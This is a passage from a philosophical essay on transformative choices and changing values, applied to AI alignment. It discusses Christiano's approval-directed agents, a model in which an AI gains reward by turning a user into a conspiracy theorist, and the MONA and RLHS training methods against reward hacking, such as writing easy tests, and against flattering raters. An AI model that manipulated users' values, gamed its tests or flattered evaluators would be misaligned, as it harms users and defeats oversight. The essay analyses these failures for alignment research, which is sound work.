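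The formula deals well with some cases in which a person would be glad either way. Pettigrew's Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone, but she will have a different child. She would come to love either child more than any she might have had instead. Suppose that her later self would value her actual child at 9 in both cases, while her earlier self gives 2 to conceiving now and 8 to waiting. Waiting then wins as long as her earlier self has any weight. The case of Harman's mother of four is harder. Suppose that her earlier self gives 2 to having a fifth child and 8 to stopping at four, and that her later utilities match the strength of her gladness, at 9 with the fifth child and 7 without. Having a fifth child then wins whenever her earlier self's weight, a,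 is below 0.25. To avoid this result, she would have to give her earlier self more weight or discount the part of the 9 that comes from attachment.

### Choosing the weights

One natural suggestion is to give a self more weight the more its values resemble the chooser's present ones. In the shorter paper that introduced his adoption example, Pettigrew considers a left-wing voter who may be right-wing in old age. It would be odd if she had to compromise between left and right today out of respect for a later self whose politics she rejects. Giving that self little weight also lets her choose by her own values, which is what Paul wants from an authentic choice.

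But the same rule would let a man dismiss parenthood just because parents care about different things than he does. Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong if the man refuses to adopt for this reason, especially since the man himself considers a parent's values acceptable. Pettigrew calls this attitude chauvinism about one's current values. The voter can perhaps say that her later self would be mistaken about politics, but the man, who prefers his friends to family life, doesn't think fathers are mistaken.

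Second-order preferences sometimes help to decide between earlier and later values. In an example of Pettigrew's, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but he would like to be a little more frivolous, like his friend Gail. He is sure that spending more time with her would move his values towards hers, and he has a reason to welcome this change because he already wants it. A prospective parent may have no such reason. Pettigrew suggests that he himself now values putting friends above family, but would value the reverse as a father. His second-order preferences would change along with his first-order ones, and any third-order preferences he used to decide between them might change too.

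Even after the weights are fixed, the recommendation can depend on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes, as Pettigrew shows by adapting an objection of Matthias Hild's. Imagine a man who might adopt a baby, equally likely to turn out quiet or lively, and suppose that only his later self counts. Months of looking after the baby will shape his tastes to fit it before he can tell which kind of child he has. With a quiet baby, he will value having a quiet child at 10 and a lively one at 0, and with a lively baby the reverse. Since he will still think each equally likely, he will value having a child at 5. If he now describes the outcome only as "adopting", it scores 5, which is less than the 6 for childlessness, so the recommendation is not to adopt. If he lists "adopting a quiet child" and "adopting a lively child" separately, each scores 10, so the recommendation is to adopt.

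Pettigrew's solution is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Under this rule, the man should adopt. The rule is clear but hard to follow in a transformative choice, because a woman who hasn't yet learned to tell joy from pleasure can't list the two separately.

### Putting two selves on one scale

The calculations so far have also taken for granted that an 8 from the later parent means more than a 6 from the earlier self. Suppose we halve the later parent's scale in the original example, so that her 8 becomes a 4:

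$$U(\text{parenthood}) = 3a + 4(1 - a) = 4 - a$$

This is below 6 whatever a is, so childlessness now wins at every weight. Yet after we halve the scale, the later parent still ranks every outcome as she did before and would accept the same gambles, because a person's preferences fix her utilities only up to a choice of zero point and unit. We therefore can't determine whether to write 8 or 4 from her preference for parenthood alone. We would have to know how strong that preference is compared with the earlier self's, and the two selves never exist at the same time.

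The zero point matters as well as the unit. If we keep the later parent's unit but subtract 3 from all her utilities, parenthood scores 3a + 5(1 − a), and childlessness again wins at every weight. This wouldn't happen in an ordinary group decision, where the same people exist whatever the group does, because subtracting 3 from one member's utilities would lower every option's score by the same amount. But the later parent exists only if the woman has a child, so changing her zero point changes the score for parenthood and not the score for childlessness.

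Economists and philosophers have the same trouble comparing utilities between different people. Pettigrew, who credits R. A. Briggs with first raising the problem for selves, works through several of their solutions. John Harsanyi's relies on empathy. Someone who knew two friends well enough could judge whether it would be better to be Ben in one situation or Camille in another, and these judgments would put both friends on one scale. Similarly, a childless man might ask whether it is worse to be himself losing his job or to be his later self as a father whose child has lost hers. Paul says the man can't answer this kind of question, because he can't take up the father's point of view. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think that such preferences make more sense than critics have supposed, but aren't a promising way to compare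 people's well-being.

The zero-one rule avoids relying on empathy by giving everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and everyone's best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that a man with a morbid imagination could raise the utility of a lemon ice cream by imagining ever more horrible tortures. Each new worst outcome is assigned 0, so the utilities of the outcomes in between rise. Parenthood may have a similar effect. If a mother fears losing her child more than anything she feared before, the zero-one rule would raise her utility for an ordinary Tuesday.

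Another approach, which Jacob Ross proposed for comparing moral theories, is to find two outcomes whose value stays the same. Pettigrew tests it on Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work for her local council as a conservation officer. She knows that police work would make her value conformity more. Her taste in ice cream presumably wouldn't change, but she can't line up her utility scales from before and after by giving chocolate and vanilla the same utilities on both. Once she is a police officer, eating chocolate ice cream means eating it as a police officer, and she values that whole outcome more than she used to. The difference in value between chocolate and vanilla may stay the same, which would give the two scales a common unit but not a common zero.

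Pettigrew's own "matching intervals solution" is another attempt to put the utility functions of a person's earlier and later selves on a common scale. The Stanford entry leaves open whether it succeeds, but reports wide agreement that future preferences can count only if some comparison between the selves is possible.

Disabled people's ratings of their own lives show that this is also a practical difficulty. In a 1999 study, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people and found that more than half of those with serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent, which most outsiders would not have expected. Suppose a man who has just lost the use of his legs rates his life at 3 out of 10, and three years later rates it at 7. His life may have become better by the standards he always had, because he learned new skills and found a house without stairs.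 He may have come to care less about running and more about his friends. Or he may be using the scale differently, as the bitten students might. Pettigrew mentions this last possibility as an explanation of why people often report much the same well-being some time after a calamity as before it. They may value their lives less than they did but rate them just as highly because they have seen how bad things can get.

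How the 7 enters a weighted sum depends on which explanation is right. If his life has improved by his old standards, the 7 can be used unchanged. If his values have changed, the 7 is a real utility, but it belongs to a different self and needs a weight. If he is using the scale differently, the 7 must be converted before it can be compared with his earlier answers. None of this is a reason to assume that disabled people overrate their lives, because people who have never been disabled may be the ones who misjudge what a 7 would be like. Harman cites Elizabeth Barnes's criticism of the idea that deaf people who are glad to be deaf are just making the best of a bad situation.

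### Selves as third parties

Paul has objected that Pettigrew's method needs these comparisons and that it treats a person's future selves as though they were other people. According to the Stanford entry's summary of her 2022 criticism, the weighted sum resembles the functions economists use to combine different citizens' preferences, but a person's future self is supposed to be that same person. Pettigrew acknowledges the resemblance. In his post for Cardiff University, he suggests treating himself as "a corporate entity" made up of selves with different values.

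The objection is strongest where the analogy with a group fails. Pettigrew counted every self's utilities because a member of a group could complain if the person deciding used only his own. A later mother could complain if her earlier self had ignored her, but if the woman stays childless, no such mother will exist to complain. The chooser is deciding who will be in the group as well as what the group will do, and most rules for group decisions are designed for a fixed membership.

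Pettigrew could accept that the earlier and later selves are the same person and still keep his formula for weighing their preferences. People already weigh their own past and future preferences when they save for a pension, without treating their past and future selves as different people. Paul's objection looks stronger as a complaint that the formula leaves something out. A woman thinking about motherhood wants to know whether to become a certain kind of person, and she could find a fair compromise between her earlier and later preferences without answering that question.

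Briggs's alternative is closer to ordinary prudence. On the Stanford entry's account, Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has over those she would have had otherwise, but no priority to her present preferences over her future ones. If the woman becomes a mother, her preferences then will count as much as her present ones and take priority over those she would have had at the same age without a child. This explains why a contented mother needn't worry about the views of the childless woman she might have been. It seems less helpful before the choice, because her decision will determine which later preferences she actually has. If she would be content either way, those preferences will support whichever option she takes.

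### A judge who has lived both lives

She might instead ask what a fully informed judge would choose for her. Philosophers since Henry Sidgwick have developed versions of this idea. In one version, a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. This approach would avoid weighing the earlier self against the later one, because the judge would have a single set of preferences, formed with complete knowledge of both lives.

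The judge would need to know what each life is like, and she may not be able to learn this from facts alone. Villiger's survey quotes David Sobel, who wrote in 1994 that people can be vividly aware of the facts of a case and yet "dead to the import" of those facts until they have a "revelatory" experience. So the judge would have to live both lives, which may change her.

Sobel considered a judge who lives each possible life in turn. Someone who has lived as a modern city dweller can't find out what it is like to grow up Amish and know little of any other way of life, because she will remember the city. With parenthood, a judge who raises a daughter first will experience childlessness as a bereavement, while one who starts out childless will know that a daughter is coming, unlike a woman who stays childless for good.

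He also considered making the judge forget each life before she starts the next, and giving back all her memories at the end. This would let her live each life as the person in it does. But she would end up remembering both a life in which she loved a daughter more than anything and decades in which she never wanted one. She might give more weight to the love because it was stronger, or to the childless life because it was calmer. Either way, she would be weighing one life's perspective against the other's, which the judge was meant to make unnecessary, and getting all her memories back at once might not leave her with good judgment.

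Connie Rosati raised a related doubt in 1995. Someone who had lived through so many experiences might be so different that the actual person would have no particular reason to accept her judgment. The woman considering motherhood could fairly ask why this judge's preferences should settle the matter when those of her own later self did not.

The fully informed judge remains useful when learning about the options doesn't change a person's values. Someone who has tasted both Vegemite and Marmite can tell her earlier self which to buy, because tasting them won't have changed what she wants from breakfast. A man who has worked in two similar offices may be almost as good a judge of which job suits him. A mother can't compare life with and without a child in this way, because she can't go back to being someone who has never had one.

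## Specifying which approval an AI system should predict

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. In his example, an AI system called Arthur takes the action that it expects its human overseer, Hugh, to rate most highly on reflection. Because Hugh rates actions, nobody has to write down in advance what a good future would look like.

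Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be fairly mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do lackluster work, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem. The disadvantage is that Arthur won't make a brilliant chess move unless Hugh can see that it is good. Christiano also wanted to avoid locking in early design decisions, so Arthur may replace Hugh with a wiser overseer if Hugh would approve. He expected the overseers to change but their values to stay the same.

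A transformative outcome violates this assumption. Christiano recognized that thinking about a question for a very long time might change Hugh's priorities, so he suggested imagining only a few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions. That keeps reflection from changing Hugh's values, but the action itself might still change them.

Suppose Arthur can accept a job abroad on Hugh's behalf or turn it down, and living abroad would change what Hugh cares about. Here are some invented ratings, from 0 to 1:

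| | Accept the job | Turn it down |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh today | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hugh five years after accepting | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Hugh five years after turning it down | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If Arthur predicts today's ratings, it should turn the job down. If it compares the ratings each action would get after Arthur took that action, it should accept, because 0.9 is more than 0.6. Arthur could also predict the ratings Hugh will actually give both actions in five years. If it expects to accept the job, it will predict that Hugh will favor accepting, by 0.9 to 0.4, and if it expects to turn the job down, it will predict that he will favor that, by 0.6 to 0.2. In either case Arthur would choose the action it expected to take, so its expectation would come true, and Christiano's rule doesn't determine which expectation Arthur should have.

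This last reading is close to a version that Christiano sketched, in which Hugh can enter ratings afterwards, including for actions that Arthur didn't take. It removes one incentive for Arthur to manipulate Hugh. Suppose an action would put Hugh in such a good mood that he rated everything 0.2 higher, but he would still rate another action 0.1 above it. Arthur would take the other action, because the good mood would raise both ratings equally. This doesn't work when an action changes the order of Hugh's ratings, as the job does.

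Whether Hugh would approve therefore has no single answer until someone specifies when he is asked and what he knows. Today's Hugh might change his rating after reading about how emigrants' lives turn out. Other people's approval may matter too, especially if Hugh has a daughter who would have to change schools.

### A model in which the judge can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) provides a way to write these differences down. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number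 of steps, called the horizon.

An ordinary MDP has one reward function, which never changes. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a family of them, and the AI system's actions can affect which one the human has. It has five elements:

- S is the set of states of the world.
- Θ (theta) is the set of "cognitive states" the human can be in. Each state θ includes whatever affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her values, beliefs and mood.
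- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the human to cognitive state θ′, if the system takes action a when they are in s and θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a human in cognitive state θ would assign to that step in the world.

A person in one cognitive state can evaluate steps that happen while she is in another. For example, both before and after having a child, a woman can have a view about years spent as a mother and years spent without children. Each step therefore has one possible score for each cognitive state.

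A policy is optimal with respect to a particular θ if no other policy has a higher expected total when that θ scores every step. The expected total is

$$V_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(1) + r_\theta(2) + \dots + r_\theta(H) \mid \pi \,\right]$$

where π is the policy, H is the horizon and r_θ(k) is the reward that θ assigns to step number k. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state that the person could reach. The designers then have to decide which reward function, or which combination of them, the system should serve.

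Because θ includes beliefs and moods, it can change without any change in basic values. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a change in appetite, or in a preference only because of new information, should count as a change in reward function. But they point out that the methods engineers use to learn reward functions from people's choices and ratings don't distinguish such changes well from changes in basic values. A system might therefore treat a user who has learned something the same as one who has become a different sort of person.

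An engineer cannot avoid the problem by making θ part of the state of the world and using a single reward function that depends on it. The obvious way to do this is to score each step by the values the person has at that step, which is itself one of the disputed answers. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen how to score whole histories, an ordinary MDP can reproduce the result if its states record everything that has happened so far. The model of changing rewards is therefore no harder to solve in principle, but the proof doesn't show how to choose the scoring.

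### When changing Bob pays

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he will be a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he will be in his natural state, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before. His rewards, which Carroll and colleagues print for a second example with the same mathematics, are as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
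|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even when he would believe them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even when he wouldn't believe them. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

There are at least three ways to score what the system does. The real-time objective scores each step by the values Bob has at that step, the initial objective scores every step by the values he had at the start, and the final objective scores every step by the values he has at the end:

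$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t} \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0} \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}$$

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system shows him conspiracy theories three times. On the real-time objective, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores the next two at 100 each, for a total of 100. If the system had done nothing, it would have scored 30. These are the totals for one to four steps, with the score for doing nothing first and the score for showing conspiracy theories at every step second:

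| Steps | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / −100 | 10 / −100 | 10 / 100 |
| 2 | 20 / 0 | 20 / −200 | 20 / 200 |
| 3 | 30 / 100 | 30 / −300 | 30 / 300 |
| 4 | 40 / 200 | 40 / −400 | 40 / 400 |

Plans that mix the two actions never beat the better of these. On the real-time objective, changing Bob becomes optimal at three steps. Changing him yields 110 less than doing nothing at the first step (−100 instead of 10) and 90 more at every later step, so it is better over H steps when 90(H − 1) is greater than 110. (A table in the paper's appendix lists changing him as optimal from two steps, but with these rewards doing nothing still scores higher at two, by 20 to 0.) On the final objective, changing him is optimal even over a single step, because only the changed Bob's opinion counts.

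Under the initial objective, the system leaves natural Bob alone however long the horizon is. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his natural state and objected, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Retraining the system on Bob's current values may not fix this lock-in, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say that he wants to remain one.

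In this model, the system correctly predicts what each Bob would say about every step. The three objectives still conflict, so better predictions wouldn't help.

The real-time result also depends on putting both Bobs on one scale, so that a 100 from influenced Bob offsets a −100 from natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong, using a person who prefers that the system do nothing both before and after it influences her. In her original state, she rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In her changed state, she rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The real-time objective therefore favors a policy that she would reject in either state. Arthur wouldn't make this mistake if it compared Hugh's ratings of both actions at the same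 moment, because the change raises both ratings equally, as in the good mood case.

Someone could defend the real-time objective here if the higher numbers meant that the changed person was living better. If she was only using the scale more generously, the gain of 30 would not reflect an improvement in her life.

### Serving the earlier values can change them

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit to argue that a system serving a person's initial values can have a reason to change them, even though the changed values would carry no weight. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

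Under the initial objective, the assistant should make Derek a poet and keep encouraging him forever, even though he will rate each step at −10 once he becomes one. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his values, which is a side effect of the life his earlier values favored. The recommendation would be the same however dissatisfied he became, because his later ratings don't count.

This example shows that serving a person's initial values can change them. It is less clear that the assistant has wronged Derek, since he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. If he had thought carefully about that unhappiness, the assistant might be respecting a considered ambition. But he may never have imagined writing poems for years while hating it, and an assistant following the initial objective would choose the same policy in either case.

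The final objective does no better, because the best plan under it is to encourage Derek at every step except the last, presumably so that his old ambition has returned by the time his judgment counts. A system that predicts hindsight approval can therefore choose both when the person looks back and which version of the person does so.

### Eight answers compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Some depend on the inaction policy, the baseline in which the system does nothing and the person's values develop without it. They define a policy as influencing someone if it gives her a different set of probable future cognitive states than inaction would.

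| Objective | Whose values judge | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | At each step, those the person has then | She is the one living through that step | The system can gain by making her easier to please |
| Final | Those she has at the end | People often refine their wants with experience | The system can gain by shaping the final judge |
| Initial | Those she has at the start | Changed values bring no reward | It can lock in her values, or change them as it did Derek's |
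| Natural shifts | At each step, those she would probably have had without the system | It leaves room for ordinary growth | It gives up on improving that growth, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each step, but her values must develop as they would have without the system | It rules out influence by design | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
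| Myopic | Those she has now, applied to the next step only | The system ignores what it could gain later | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | It works well if they are right | They have to justify the choice, and serving those values may still change them |
| Unanimous improvement | Every set she could come to have | No set of values rates the result below inaction | Inaction is often the only option left |

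The privileged values could be those of a fully informed judge. Carroll and colleagues mention Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In practice, nobody can put a person into that condition and record her answers.

If Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is at least three steps, a system optimizing the real-time or final objective turns him into a conspiracy theorist. A system optimizing the privileged objective does the same if its designers have privileged influenced Bob's values, which would be an odd choice. Under the other five objectives, the system leaves him alone, but Diana's case casts doubt on whether this is a good reason to prefer them.

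Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired and will resent it. Her rewards are exactly Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy theories". Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone. However, an objective that uses only the rewards, actions and probabilities has to treat the two cases the same way, because they don't differ in any of these.

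One reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different. Perhaps the difference is that Diana hired the trainer, or that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that anyone could write a special rule for two simple examples. They doubt that designers could do this for a social media feed, where every choice of content may push people towards some hobby or political party. The Russian nobleman's case raises a similar problem. His argument for binding his later self depended on the merits of giving land to peasants, and the numbers that describe how strongly each self feels do not include those merits.

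### Proofs and examples

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. A system that acts only where the benefit is clear may do very little, but designers who instead decide which kinds of influence are acceptable may get this wrong. The researchers suggest that there may be no straightforward solution. They are cautiously optimistic, though, because people manage to help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how to do it, and AI assistants might learn to do so acceptably too.

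Part of this argument is a theorem about the real-time objective. The theorem covers cases with finitely many possibilities, no randomness and two cognitive states, where the person can move from the first state to the second but never back. Suppose the best long-run average reward per step she can get after the change exceeds the best she can get without it by a fixed margin. Then, over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes her, because any reward lost in changing her is lost only once, while the advantage keeps accumulating. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, since he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies.

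The theorem gives a condition under which a system benefits from influencing a person, but it doesn't show that the influence is bad. If the person in the second state is a pupil who has learned to enjoy reading, many people would be glad that the system had an incentive to bring about that change.

Carroll and colleagues use examples such as Bob and Derek to show that the other objectives fail. One example is enough to show that an objective isn't safe in every setting, but not how often it would fail with real users. The examples also don't rule out objectives that they didn't examine, such as Pettigrew's weighted sum over selves. Some of the verdicts also rely on intuition. Carroll and colleagues label each recommended policy desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and say that readers may disagree.

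They also assume that doing nothing is a well-defined option. In one example, a recommender system can offer either ordinary news or clickbait, and they treat offering news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The same difficulty would arise with a system that had been running a society's schools for twenty years, because switching it off might change the pupils more than leaving it on.

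### Rewarding foresight or hindsight

Designers could keep a system from changing Bob by having it look less far ahead, since under the real-time objective changing him increases total reward only from the third step. This would not work for the news reader, because clickbait brings more reward immediately and reduces it only later, when the reader loses trust in the recommendations. A system that optimizes one step at a time will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can account for the later loss and avoid it. But a longer horizon may introduce other problems, such as making it worthwhile to get the reader addicted.

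A training method that Farquhar and colleagues describe in *MONA* (2025) separates how far ahead the system optimizes from how far ahead the overseer looks. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes one step in order to earn an undeserved reward at a later one. A programming assistant might write very easy tests, for example, so that its faulty program will pass them. Under MONA, the reward for a step is

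$$r = r^I + r^A$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. Training makes the system maximize this sum for each step separately. A step that makes a later reward easier to get earns no credit for that reward. It earns credit only if the overseer thinks it is a useful step.

The assistant can then benefit from good tests if the overseer recognizes that they are good, but not from easy tests just because its program later passes them. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this reduces multi-step hacking but still lets the system exploit mistakes in how the overseer rates a single step, a problem they consider easier to deal with.

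MONA rewards foresight approval. If natural Bob were the overseer, he would rate showing him conspiracy theories very low, and influenced Bob's later enthusiasm could not offset that rating. Farquhar and colleagues didn't design the method for an overseer whose values change, so we can only infer what it would do in that case. Its most likely weakness is a change in values that the overseer doesn't foresee. Suppose a head teacher oversees an AI system that recommends changes to the curriculum. She approves a small change because it looks useful, and working with it for a year slightly alters what she thinks school is for. She then judges the next change by her new standards. After ten years, she may have approved every step and ended up with a school she would have rejected at the outset. The system needn't have planned any of this. Ullmann-Margalit called this drifting, except that here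 someone has approved each step.

The designers could prevent the drift by using the head teacher's original standards throughout, but they would then be serving her initial values, which risks lock-in and a repeat of Derek's case. MONA's foresight is also less reliable than the initial objective in Carroll and colleagues' model, because an actual overseer scores the consequences she expects, while the system in the model scores real consequences by the earlier values.

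The source of the overseer's estimates also matters. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that pick the video predicted to lead to the most watch time over the whole session. Each choice looks myopic, but if engineers keep retraining the predictor on what users go on to watch, the system will, under idealized conditions, learn the same policy as one trained to maximize long-run watch time. MONA could have a similar problem if engineers trained a model of r^A on how satisfied overseers were later. A step that made the overseer easier to satisfy would then receive a high estimate, so the system would again have an incentive to change her.

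The second method of 2025 addresses the problem of people judging answers too early. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A shopper may give a high rating to an assistant that tells him a camera is waterproof, and learn that it isn't only when he takes it swimming. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A model can then earn a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

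Liang and colleagues call their method *RLHS* (2025), for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". Before an evaluator gives feedback, the method shows them a simulation of what would happen next. Before rating the advice, the shopper would learn that the camera had failed underwater. They tested this in simulations of three kinds of consulting task and in experiments with people. Users' choices turned out significantly better for them with RLHS than with training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. Liang and colleagues also found some evidence that the benefit carried over from one task to another. They warn that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages and complicated causes.

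In the camera example, the shopper wants the same thing before and after the purchase, so his later rating corrects the earlier one with new information. If an outcome would change what a person cared about, the result of training would depend on who judged that outcome, though either judgment could be called hindsight. Suppose the method showed natural Bob a description of himself a year later, cheerfully sending conspiracy theories to his relatives. He would probably be appalled, and his feedback would teach the system to leave him alone. But if the simulation included influenced Bob's own rating, and training used that rating, the system would learn to convert him.

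When natural Bob does the judging, the method resembles the test for a change in basic preferences, in which the earlier self answers again with the later self's information. It also has the same limitation. A deaf man who read a simulated account of his life with a cochlear implant would still be rating it without knowing what hearing is like. His rating would be well-informed foresight approval, even though it counts as hindsight approval under this method.

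Liang and colleagues' results show that it can be better to ask people for their judgment after they have seen the consequences. That is a good reason to predict later approval when someone is choosing a camera, but a weaker one when they are choosing a religion, because it assumes that the person will differ later only in knowing more. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Farquhar and colleagues set out to test their methods on a judge whose values change.

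### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no common scale for comparing some of those values. Expected utility theory also leaves open which preferences are acceptable. They add that it is unclear what it means to align a system with someone's preferences when those preferences change or conflict.

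They propose that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A system with a narrow task would follow standards specific to that task, while a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Systems could serve people with very different aims while following rules that limit harm to everyone, so nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into a single set.

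This proposal deals well with Bob and Diana. A personal trainer's role includes urging clients to exercise when they don't feel like it, at least if they have signed up for that, whereas a video feed has no such mandate to change what people believe. The table of rewards left out this information about roles. In Derek's case, a good careers adviser would describe what poets' lives are like and let him decide, without trying to maximize the satisfaction of either his earlier or his later self. Some norms also apply no matter who is judging. For instance, a rule against deceiving users would forbid a system to convert Bob with invented evidence, without anyone having to forecast whether he would be pleased afterwards.

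Other norms still need a rule for whose wishes count. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order a burger. A waiter would bring the burger, while a dietitian might at least remind her of her earlier instruction. A general-purpose assistant may have to fill both roles, so telling it to be a good assistant doesn't determine which of Alice's instructions it should follow. Someone would have to decide how much authority her earlier self should have over her later one and write a more specific rule, perhaps one that lets her bind herself for a week but not for a year.

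Timing also matters when people agree on the standards. Suppose parents, teachers and pupils negotiate the norms for an AI system that will do much of the teaching in their country. Fixing the norms for good would impose their present values on everyone who comes later. But if later generations can revise the norms, the revisers will be adults whom the system helped to educate, and their approval may partly reflect its teaching. Human schools have always had this problem, and most people don't think it makes education illegitimate, but they do distinguish education from indoctrination. Role norms for AI teachers would have to include that distinction too. It can't be based on pupils' later approval, because successful indoctrination would also produce approval.

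## Testing whether an AI system can predict approval after values change

Suppose designers have decided that an AI system should predict how its overseer will judge its action five years later. The system still has to make that prediction, and people often make such predictions badly when they rely on imagination. Other people's reports help only when they come from similar people. But an AI system could read far more reports than any person and find patterns that people have missed, so a good enough system might seem to remove the problem.

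Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that even an AI system with no biases, which draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, could not predict whether a person will approve of a transformative choice after their values change. His reason is that the data for such choices usually don't exist.

### What an ideal predictor would lack

AI systems already estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. They learn from records that describe earlier prisoners and show which ones reoffended. To use this method to predict how much a woman would value being a parent, a system would need records of how much other parents value it.

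Records of other parents' utilities would be useless on their own, because each person's scale has its own zero point and unit. The system would need two anchors, which are points it could match between her scale and theirs. For example, we can convert any temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit once we know that water freezes at 0°C or 32°F and boils at 100°C or 212°F. Villiger thinks utilities have no such anchors.

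Ratings are easier to collect. Parents could rate how much they like parenthood from 1 ("extremely unliked") to 7 ("extremely liked"), and the system could predict that someone with this woman's profile would give it a 6. But the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than that from 6 to 7, and she may understand the labels differently than other parents do. Liking an outcome is also only part of valuing it.

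The system could also ignore values and predict preferences from behavior, as Netflix can by tracking which films a viewer watches instead of measuring how much she values them. Villiger argues that this fails for parenthood because people who decide to have children don't know beforehand what being a parent will be worth to them, so their decision doesn't show which option has the higher expected value.

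Villiger concludes that more data about the woman herself would only place her in a narrower reference class. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor" for patients who can't speak for themselves. It would combine data about other people with the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media posts. If the woman used such a system to decide about parenthood, its data might include how many baby videos she watches and how often she photographs her friends' babies. But to predict anything from these facts, the system would need a generalization, such as that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more.

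The system might instead find a pattern in her own life. Perhaps the more warmly she wrote about an option beforehand, the more she valued it afterward. But none of those options resembled parenthood. The system can therefore use other people's values about parenthood or her own values about other things, and Villiger asks how to choose between them if they lead to different predictions.

The argument so far concerns an epistemic gap, since nobody knows how much she would value being a parent. Villiger then supposes that the AI system closes this gap and also correctly predicts how her values would change. She would still face what he calls a metaphysical gap, because she would feel alienated from the person she would become. A chatbot trained on her data, then altered to simulate years of parenthood, might make that person seem more familiar. But it would only imitate a parent, and Villiger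 doubts it would help more than talking to a real parent who used to be like her. Someone would also still have to decide how much weight to give her present and future preferences.

### Where many people have already changed

Only the epistemic gap limits how accurately the system can predict approval. The metaphysical gap doesn't, because predicting a judgment doesn't require sharing the perspective behind it, though feeling alienated from her future self may matter a great deal to someone making the choice.

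For parenthood, the epistemic gap also looks smaller if the system has to predict approval instead of utility. "Do you approve of having become a parent?" can have a yes-or-no answer, so a system could learn to predict it much as it learns to predict reoffending, without any anchors, though the answer wouldn't show how strongly anyone felt. Personal data only narrows the reference class, but that can be very useful. A doctor interpreting a blood test also relies on what happened to other patients, but her prediction is still about this patient.

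Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

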